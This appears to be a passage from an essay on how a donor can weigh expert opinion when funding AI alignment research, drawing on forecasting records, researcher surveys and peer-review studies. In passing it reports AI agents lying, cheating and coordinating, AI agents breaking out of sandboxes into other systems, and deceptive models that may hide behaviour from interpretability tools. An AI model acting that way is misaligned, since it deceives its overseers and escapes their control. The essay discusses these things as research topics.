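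Ngo then worked through an example closer to the choice between agendas. In it, an organisation's work is valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's central claims are true. Yudkowsky thinks this 90 per cent likely, and everyone else thinks it 10 per cent likely. A donor who suspects overconfidence halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45 per cent, gives it 30 per cent of the weight, and gives the other 70 per cent to everyone else's. The result is 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or 20.5 per cent. Deferring to Yudkowsky to this extent makes the organisation look about twice as valuable as ignoring him would.

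This seems useful for limiting any one person's influence, but it leaves out how much the work would achieve if the claims were true. Shah had already pointed out that people also defer to experts about how useful different actions are, and that these estimates can differ by factors of thousands. A record of forecasts can help a donor decide whether an expert's 90 per cent confidence should be 45, but not whether the expert is right that one project is a thousand times as useful as another, because that belief comes from a theory that no dated forecast has tested.

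Ngo and Garfinkel may both be right about different stages of a donor's work. A donor drawing up a list of agendas to consider can reasonably include those of original thinkers who have made some bad predictions, since one good idea can be worth many failures. But the donor should care a lot about whether an expert's confidence has been justified before when deciding how much of the million pounds should depend on it.

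### AI forecasters

A donor might prefer forecasts from an AI system, which has no reputation to defend. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's standard test. The test mixes questions about data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. On the market and website questions, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median. The institute noted that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate statistically how they would do now.

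Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving but are compared with human forecasts from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and made few updates. Superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and revise them as news arrives, and teams are more accurate than individuals. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems copy the markets. In an earlier test by the institute, the forecasts GPT-4.5 made after seeing market prices had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

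Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but anyone can check most of it, and the institute had already admitted the problem with the 2024 baseline. A contest with current human opponents is better evidence. The forecasting site Metaculus has repeatedly matched a team of AI systems against ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026, their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten still beat every individual AI system (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). An AI also won the site's seasonal cup for the first time that year (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

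Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as showing that professionals were beating AI systems "by a large margin". That is no longer true, so a donor can now reasonably use a good AI system for short-term forecasts, provided it has a track record. In the summer contest, a team of the ten best AI systems almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 was about 12 points behind.

Whether an AI system copies market forecasts may matter more to a donor than to most users. A system that follows the markets will be accurate about interest rates, because thousands of traders have already studied them. Few people trade on whether a particular interpretability method will work on next year's models, so the system would have to make its own forecast, and its record on interest rates is weak evidence of how good that forecast would be.

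### Forecasts about the agendas themselves

Nearly all of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, how people will use it, or how dangerous it will be. They provide very little information about which research will make it safer. Someone who foresaw the Olympiad medals, the benchmark scores and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would deserve considerable trust about the speed of AI progress, but might still have no idea whether to fund proofs of safety or better training.

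One reason for the gap is that success in alignment is hard to define. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give less than a 1 per cent chance that reading a typical set of alignment papers would help someone become an effective researcher, whereas Shah would give more than 50 per cent. On those numbers, a yes would favour Shah's view of the value of existing research by a likelihood ratio of more than 50. But to settle the question, the two would first have to agree on who counts as an effective researcher, and Shah admitted that the question needed a better definition.

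Another reason is that research happens only if someone pays for it. If a donor rejects a proposal, nobody finds out whether the team would have succeeded. So the forecasts have to be conditional on the grant, and the donor can score only forecasts about projects that were funded.

A donor could commission such forecasts for very little. Each team would list a few results it expects to achieve within two years, and both teams would give a probability for each result. Suppose an interpretability team says there is a 70 per cent chance that its tool will find hidden goals that other researchers have planted in a model, and its rival says 20 per cent. If the tool works, the ratio is 70 to 20, or 3.5, in the interpretability team's favour. If it fails, the ratio is 80 to 30, or about 2.7, in the rival's favour. The donor should choose results that could fail for different reasons. Otherwise,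 multiplying the ratios could count one piece of luck several times, as it does with the three AI benchmarks.

The method doesn't help a donor choose between teams that agree about the likely result but disagree about its importance. For example, a critic of provable safety might give the other team a 90 per cent chance of delivering its verified software on time. If that team also says 90 per cent, the ratio will be 1 whether or not it delivers, and the donor will have learned nothing about whether verified software can restrain a system smarter than the people who wrote the specification.

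## Surveys of experts and what agreement is worth

If forecasts don't settle a question, a donor can still ask more experts. Researchers often survey people who work on AI, but mostly about how dangerous it is or how fast companies should develop it. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on which risks matter most. Neither survey shows a donor which research to fund, because experts who fear the same risk may trust different remedies.

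### Ratings of 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked about research directly. The team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers on the topics, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics. Most of the others worked in companies or non-profits, and only one worked mainly for a government.

The survey covered 105 areas of technical research. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew about, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage). The other, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien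 and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

The top-ranked area was forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. The next four were tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tests for deception and scheming, monitoring of AI agents, and tests of hacking ability. The table shows areas that correspond to the main alignment agendas, out of the 76 with enough ratings to rank.

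| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception and scheming | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
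| Embedded agency (part of agent foundations) | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (ambitious interpretability) | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |
| Training with AI feedback | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 10 |

Neither of the donor's two proposals ranked high. Formal verification came 54th, and training with AI feedback, probably the closest match to the other proposal, came 69th. The low rank for a training method also supports the suspicion that so many people work on training because companies need it, not because experts think it is the best way to reduce severe harm.

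The exact ranks mean little, however, because so few people rated each area. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, the area would have fallen to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

Different people also rated different areas, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Respondents chose categories that matched their expertise, so specialists in monitoring, for example, probably rated monitoring. If one group is more enthusiastic about its subject, or more generous with high marks, its subject will rank higher. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how many people were rating their own work.

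The wording also favours some agendas. Research that needs ten years of theory will score badly on a question about progress within two years, even if it is the only research that would eventually work. The threshold for severe harm puts an accident that kills 101 people in the same category as a takeover that kills everyone, although agent foundations researchers work almost entirely on preventing the takeover.

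The amount of disagreement may be more useful to a donor than the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues measured it by variance, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer. Choosing among the five answers at random would have produced an average variance of 2. Verifiable and robust architectures had the highest variance in the survey, 2.80, so the experts were more divided than if they had answered at random. Feature and circuit analysis came next at 2.56. The lowest was 0.29, for detecting abilities that models have but do not show in tests. All 16 people who rated that area thought it at least fairly tractable.

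An agenda with a middling average rating may have some raters who think it excellent and others who think it nearly worthless. A donor who can make several small grants, and would accept a few failures for one large success, might prefer such an agenda to one that everybody considers mediocre.

The experts mostly agreed about ways to find out whether a model is dangerous but disagreed more about ways to make it safe. They were also fairly united about applying interpretability methods but split over the more ambitious attempt to explain a model's circuits. A donor who heard only that "experts support interpretability" would miss this difference.

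### Surveys of alignment researchers

An earlier survey avoided the problem of different raters by asking everyone about all the main directions. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, gives the answers of about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, nearly all of whom had seen a post on the forum LessWrong. They were keenest on evaluations and interpretability, then on various ways of improving current training. They were less keen on having AI solve alignment, and least keen on theory, which in this survey included provably safe designs.

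Respondents did not think existing research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. A donor could reasonably take this as a reason to fund something unpopular. Berg and colleagues draw that conclusion, but they work for AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches. They suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because the work brings quick, measurable and prestigious results. If they are right, that would also explain the similar ranking in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which asked specifically about measurable progress within two years.

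In February 2026, 59 people attending an invitation-only meeting on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. They could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and government policy. The question was about additional resources, so respondents could have left out technical research because they thought it already had enough. In papers written for the same meeting, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money. They disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether getting AI to do the research was a real plan.

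In *What is the alignment community thinking*, CaML, a group that works on making AI systems compassionate, compares the views of a panel of 14 researchers with those of readers of an online forum. The panel was divided over whether deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while 84 per cent of the forum voters agreed that they would. Some panellists said it depended on whether developers trained models in ways that pushed them to fool the tools.

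The panellists' reasons are more useful to a donor than their votes, because the donor can ask an interpretability team how it would stop training from teaching a model to hide. The panellists were researchers, but one commenter estimated that about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or AI sentience, and work in those fields gives them no special knowledge of whether a model can fool an interpretability tool. CaML acknowledged that the panel was unrepresentative.

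### Experts who do not know the research

A donor could instead ask people who work on machine learning in general, a much larger group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 10 per cent of the people invited by email replied.

Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The clusters are loose, since Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1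 is a perfect correlation. Still, someone who expects AI to remain a tool will see little point in an agenda meant to stop an AI takeover, however good the research is.

Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the agendas. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field found that 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. For scalable oversight, the agenda that includes debate, the figure was 58 per cent. Twenty-one per cent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but the abstract misleadingly reports this as the share who "had heard of" it.

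Respondents who knew less about these ideas were also less worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

This explanation may be right, but the survey does not establish it. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about alignment, so concern could lead to familiarity as well as result from it. Safety researchers could also account for much of the link. They were both worried and familiar with the terms, they made up 9 per cent of the sample, and most of them came from one fellowship programme. The link was weak in any case. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking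 that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

Field also ran a small experiment. Respondents rated their beliefs before and after reading a short passage, which was either a warning about AI or other technology, or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would become worried if they knew the arguments.

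Respondents could also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. About half agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most did not know that term. There were gaps in knowledge on both sides, since the more worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

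The survey gives donors a good reason to find out what a distinguished computer scientist knows before relying on their opinion of an agenda. If someone dismisses scalable oversight but cannot describe how a debate between two AI systems is supposed to help, their opinion is little better than a novice's. Donors can check this by asking for a description and sending it to a researcher who works on debate.

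### The Singapore Consensus

Governments and companies have tried to produce an agreed list of research priorities. The first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It began as a combination of existing lists, including ones from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and was revised after several rounds of comments.

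The 2026 edition followed much the same process. Singapore AISI sorted the research into four groups: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient. The last group became separate in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The steering committee included Tegmark, the advocate of proofs, and the contributors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

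When people with such different interests agree that a problem deserves research, a policymaker can be fairly confident that it isn't only one company's concern. But the writers set out to record points of broad consensus, so the document shows agreement. It also does not rank rival approaches.

The process also makes it easy to count the same opinion twice. If Anthropic lists a problem as important and the Singapore Consensus then lists it too, the second list is partly a copy of the first. The second list adds evidence only to the extent that the other participants would have removed the item if they had thought it was a mistake.

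A ranking exercise can create the same difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's responses. This lets them learn from one another, but they may also move towards the majority just because it is the majority. A donor can look at the first round to see how many experts reached a view on their own.

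### Goldman's calculation

Goldman showed with probabilities why a follower's agreement adds nothing. Suppose the question is whether a certain interpretability tool will find hidden goals in next year's models. Call the claim that it will H, and suppose that an expert, X, believes H. The novice should multiply the odds on H by this likelihood ratio:

*probability that X believes H if H is true ÷ probability that X believes H if H is false*

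Now the novice learns that a second expert, Y, believes H as well. The novice already knows what X thinks, so the second ratio has to take that into account:

*probability that Y believes H if X does and H is true ÷ probability that Y believes H if X does and H is false*

If Y believes whatever X believes, both of these probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if Y copies only some of X's opinions, without regard to whether they are right. For example, if Y adopts 80 per cent of X's right opinions and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, the ratio is 80 to 80. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The ratio rises above 1 only if Y meets the condition of conditional independence.

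Suppose each expert who studies the question separately has a 75 per cent chance of getting it right. Each one's opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 75 to 25, or 3. A novice who starts with even odds and hears three such experts support H should reach odds of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is about 96 per cent confidence.

If the second and third experts are followers of the first, the odds for H are only 3 × 1 × 1, or 3 to 1, which is 75 per cent. Suppose two other experts have each studied the question independently and reject H, which together gives odds of 9 to 1 against it. Dividing 9 by 3 leaves odds of 3 to 1 against H, so the novice should be only 25 per cent confident in H, even though three experts support it and two reject it.

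Most colleagues fall between an independent expert and a follower. Suppose the other two supporters heard about H from the first but then looked for mistakes. If each would agree 90 per cent of the time when H is true and 60 per cent of the time when it is false, each one's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5. The supporters' combined odds are then 3 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 6.75 to 1, which is still less than the dissenters' 9 to 1. One more colleague of the same kind would put the supporters ahead.

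Goldman notes that a second expert can also add evidence by reaching the same conclusion independently, for instance through a different experiment. A novice doesn't need to understand the technical details to ask how each expert reached their view.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work on the same subject are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they never influence each other directly.

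A shared influence also limits how much evidence many experts can provide. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that, if H is false, everyone in the field will still believe it because they all learned the same mistaken assumption. Universal agreement is then at most ten times as likely if H is true as if it is false. A novice who starts at even odds can therefore never get above 10 to 1 from that agreement, whether they ask 20 experts or 2,000.

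### How independent alignment researchers are

Alignment researchers share many influences. Large numbers work for the same few companies, and others depend on the same funders. O'Brien and colleagues describe recent work in four of the areas their respondents rated highly, and the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had funded work in all four.

Researchers also tend to enter the field through the same few training programmes, where a senior mentor usually proposes the project. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collects the projects offered by four of these programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and describes them as bets on what the next researchers should learn. If one mentor supervises ten people on interpretability and all ten later call it promising, the donor learns much less than they would from ten independent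 opinions. The ten may have applied to that mentor because they already liked the subject, and they have had less time to study the alternatives.

In the 2024 survey by Berg and colleagues, most respondents were under 30 and only about 40 per cent had worked on alignment for two years or more. Respondents were very good at predicting which research directions their colleagues would favour. Anyone who wanted to follow the majority would therefore have known its view, though this doesn't show that respondents copied one another.

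Hiring can make a field appear to agree even if nobody changes their mind. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious research. If employers mostly hire people to run evaluations, people who believe in evaluations will find work and stay to answer surveys, while some with other ideas will leave. A later survey will show strong support for evaluations, whether or not they are the best use of money.

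One critic of the February 2026 survey of safety leaders wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, given them essays by prominent people with that outlook, and then presented their answers as the views of leaders in the field. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30 per cent of the thinking on the subject. One organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought the critic exaggerated it, because many attendees had formed their opinions long before and had probably answered before reading the essays.

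Another commenter listed other groups with their own ways of thinking, including people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these groups had been reasonably well represented. AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, are another group. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety and ethics as largely separate fields that often use the same words for different purposes. O'Brien and colleagues received too few ratings to rank any of their areas on fairness, ethics, privacy or accountability.

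These divisions are helpful to a donor because two people from the same group have probably read the same essays, while a mathematician in agent foundations and an academic who trains models have learned from different people and would tend to make different mistakes. If the mathematician and the academic both think an evaluation method is worth funding, their agreement is probably better evidence than that of ten colleagues at one company. The commenter who listed the groups also suggested judging a meeting's diversity by whether it includes each group's strongest critics of the general opinion. A donor can use the same test when choosing whom to consult, and should ask each person separately.

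Open disagreement within the field also suggests that researchers do not all repeat each other's views. In reply to Braun, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms, had probably been "pretty bad" for AI safety overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. Interpretability was one of the two most popular directions in the 2024 survey, so Shlegeris cannot have been just repeating what most colleagues thought. But Redwood developed the AI control agenda, which competes with interpretability for staff and money, so a donor should not treat his opinion as neutral.

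### Disagreement as a sign of immaturity

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call disagreement among experts "a sign of an immature technical field" in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. But the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI disagree about superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about it, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger.

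Yudkowsky and Soares say that disagreement among experts fits their picture of AI, as a field at the stage of alchemy, better than it fits a mature science, though they do not claim that it proves their book's argument. In terms of likelihood ratios, they are claiming that this much disagreement is more common in immature fields than in mature ones.

This seems right for disagreements about how something works, but less so for disagreements about its consequences or what to do about it. The physicists who built the atomic bomb understood it well, yet in 1945 they disagreed about whether to use it on Japan. Jha and colleagues trace conflicts between alignment agendas to different ideas of what could go wrong and different values, and both kinds of conflict could occur in a mature science. Anderson, too, regarded disagreement at the frontier of a science as normal.

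Some of the disagreement about AI does concern how the technology works. In Field's survey, 27 per cent of experts thought existing kinds of machine learning could produce AGI, and safety researchers were much more likely than academics to think so. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, experts were most divided about whether verifiable architectures would help and whether modest funding would bring progress. Engineers in a mature field would not usually disagree this much about such questions.

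Other evidence shows more directly that the field is immature. Singapore AISI calls the evaluation of AI systems an emerging science and an immature field, and the companies that build large models cannot explain in detail how they work. Someone who already knows this learns little more from Hinton and LeCun's disagreement. Agreement would not have shown that the field was mature either, since people also agree when they follow the same guru.

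A donor has to choose between agendas even if the field is immature, and supporters of several agendas can cite that immaturity in their favor. An interpretability researcher can say that people need to understand models before they can make them safe. A researcher in AI control can say that understanding will come too late, so people need safeguards that work without it. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies should stop building more powerful systems.

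They advise anyone unsure whom to believe to evaluate the arguments. That is reasonable for people who can follow the arguments, but hearing both sides did little to help the less skilled judges in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

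## Studies of credentials and peer review

Donors who cannot judge a technical argument often rely on the verdicts of prize committees, employers, journal editors and grant reviewers, whom Goldman calls meta-experts. These verdicts are easy to look up. They are more useful when they favor one rival expert over another, and when a second set of judges would usually have reached the same verdicts.

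### Three winners of one prize

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technology behind today's language models. All three rank at the top of Anderson's ladder of expertise, yet they disagree about both how dangerous AI is and what researchers should build.

Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that he sees a "significant chance" that AI will exterminate mankind. He wants development to slow down and thinks far too little effort goes into working out how people could share the planet with a superintelligence. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI. His best-known research suggestion, which Fortune (2025) reported from a conference, is that companies should give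 AI "maternal instincts", so that it protects people as a mother protects a baby. This is more a goal for research than a method. He was still urging it in mid-2026, when *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (TechNews, 2026) described cognitive scientists disputing it.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio blames this behaviour on how companies train their models. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and then trial-and-error training rewards whatever completes the task or pleases the raters. He thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose, and that the resulting misbehaviour could get worse as models improve. His organisation LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and is developing an alternative called Scientist AI.

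The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. In the design described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), software first rewrites the training text so that most of it takes the form "this person claimed X on this date". The predictor then treats each claim as something to explain, without assuming it is true. Training pushes its estimates towards the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would give after seeing all the data. Because training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone acts on an answer, it should have no incentive to distort its answers. The predictor could screen an AI agent's proposed actions by estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking the risky ones.

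Bengio and his co-authors prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that few possible predictors do this and training does not encourage it. The proof does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse the predictor. The step that rewrites the training text is so far only a list of requirements.

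LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. He told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were badly designed (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and argued that AI improves too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he expects machines to match people in every domain eventually. But he doesn't think intelligence brings a desire to take over. In an older interview, Time's *Yann LeCun*, he attributed that desire to species that live in social hierarchies.

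*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs, because he considers large language models a dead end. He wants to build "world models", which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A planning program can then search for actions that lead to a chosen result. For safety, engineers would build in goals and limits that the system could not depart from. The Decoder gives some of his examples, including empathy, subservience to humans and not running people over. Simple rules like the last one look feasible, but it is much less clear how an engineer would specify empathy precisely enough for a planner to follow it.

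Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun about the danger of AI, but the three divide differently over what to build. LeCun described Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts as a simplified version of his own idea, since both would give an AI built-in drives, while Bengio wants a predictor with no goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a comment, apparently by LeCun, that his recommendation is "the exact opposite of Yoshua's" and that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate people. A donor who followed the majority of the three would therefore side against LeCun on the danger and possibly with him on what to build.

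The Turing Award doesn't help a donor choose between Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, because all three have it. Their other distinctions differ. Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize in Physics, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at one of the world's largest technology companies. To use these distinctions, the donor would need to know whether citations, a Nobel Prize or a senior post best predicts good judgement about AI safety. All three men earned them mainly for making neural networks work.

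Bengio's history is another reason for caution about deferring to credentials. In an open letter, Bengio (2026) admits that he used to play down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A donor who deferred to him because of his Turing Award would have received nearly opposite advice in 2019 and 2026.

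The donor can learn more from what the three expect to happen. If LeCun is right about the incidents, agents in properly built sandboxes should rarely cause new ones, even as they become more capable. If Bengio is right, more capable agents trained in the same way should keep finding ways around better sandboxes. Neither man appears to have published a probability for these predictions, but a donor could ask them for one.

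### Two committees and the same papers

Most researchers have not won a famous prize, so donors have to use more ordinary credentials. In machine learning, one of the most valued is a paper at NeurIPS, a conference that accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. The organisers have twice tested how much acceptance depends on who reviews the paper.

In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. The table shows what happened to the 166 papers that both committees judged.

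| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26 per cent. Most of the papers they agreed on were ones they both rejected. Of the 44 papers that the first committee accepted, the second accepted only half. If the second committee had chosen the same number of papers at random, it would have accepted about a quarter of those 44.

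The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed about 23 per cent of the papers. As in the first experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had rerun the review, so growth had not made reviewing noticeably more arbitrary. The analysis also suggested that accepting fewer papers would make reviewing more arbitrary, which is a problem for a funder who can support only one proposal in ten.

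People who know a paper well also disagree about its merits, so careless reviewing probably doesn't explain all the disagreement among reviewers. In a survey at the 2021 conference, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked authors who had submitted several papers to rank them by scientific contribution. When co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed about a third of the time. The median author also gave their paper a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but only about a quarter of papers were accepted. A donor should expect similar optimism in a grant proposal.

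The reviews still contained information. In 2014, each committee accepted 50 per cent of the papers that the other had accepted and 17 per cent of those that the other had rejected. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked at the papers again seven years later. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between the reviewers' scores and later citations. Among rejected papers, many of which had since been published elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

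### Scores for grant applications

Judging a grant application is closer to the donor's task, because reviewers must assess work that nobody has done yet. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports the most pessimistic result. The researchers recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. Forty-three experienced reviewers assessed 25 real cancer research applications, with several scoring each one.

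On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about how to turn their comments into numbers. One might list several weaknesses and still give a good score, while another marked an application down heavily for fewer. An applicant's result seemed to depend more on who read the application than on what it proposed.

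Li and Agha (2015) reached a more favourable verdict in *Big names or big ideas*. They compared the review scores of more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with what the projects later produced. Projects whose scores were one standard deviation worse led to 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. The comparison controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers apparently noticed something about the proposals that a list of credentials would not have shown.

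The two findings are compatible. All 25 applications in the experiment by Pier and colleagues were good enough for the NIH to fund, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision. Reviewers who could easily tell a strong application from a hopeless one might still be unable to rank 25 strong ones. The experiment also compared individual reviewers, while Li and Agha used the scores of whole panels, and averaging cancels out some of the reviewers' quirks. Li and Agha also had data on 130,000 projects, enough to detect even a weak relationship between scores and results.

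Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) tested the first of these explanations in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 projects that scored in the top 20 per cent, and found that the scores poorly predicted which of these would be productive. This range matters to most funders, who receive many more good applications than they can pay for.

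Even across the full range, the relationship would not help much with a choice between two proposals, because citations vary so much between projects. Suppose that about one project in six gets more than 2.7 times the typical number of citations, and that citations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A project that scores one standard deviation better than another, and so typically gets about 15 per cent more citations, would then beat it only about 55 per cent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 55 to 45, or 1.2. A donor choosing once would gain very little from following the scores, though a foundation that funds hundreds of projects would still gain something because small advantages add up.

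Citations are also an imperfect measure of success, especially in alignment. Reviewers belong to the same field as the researchers who later cite the paper, so a reviewer can predict citations by guessing what colleagues will like. If the field overrates a method for making AI safe, papers about it will get high review scores and many citations, and the correlation between the two will look like evidence that peer review works.

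### A famous name on the paper

Reviewers who know the author's name may be partly judging the author. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, then a little-known research associate. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it for a journal and received over 500 reviews. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and others no name.

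The reviewers all read the same text, but 65 per cent recommended rejection when they saw Inoua's name, 48 per cent when they saw no name, and 23 per cent when they saw Smith's. The odds that a reviewer would not recommend rejection were about six times as high with Smith's famous name (77 to 23) as with Inoua's unknown one (35 to 65).

A reviewer might reasonably favour a Nobel laureate's paper, because nobody can check every step and a laureate may be less likely to have made a mistake in the parts the reviewer skipped. But a donor who treats the prize and the favourable review as separate reasons for trust counts the prize twice. A good review of an unknown researcher's paper is more informative, because the author's reputation didn't contribute to it.

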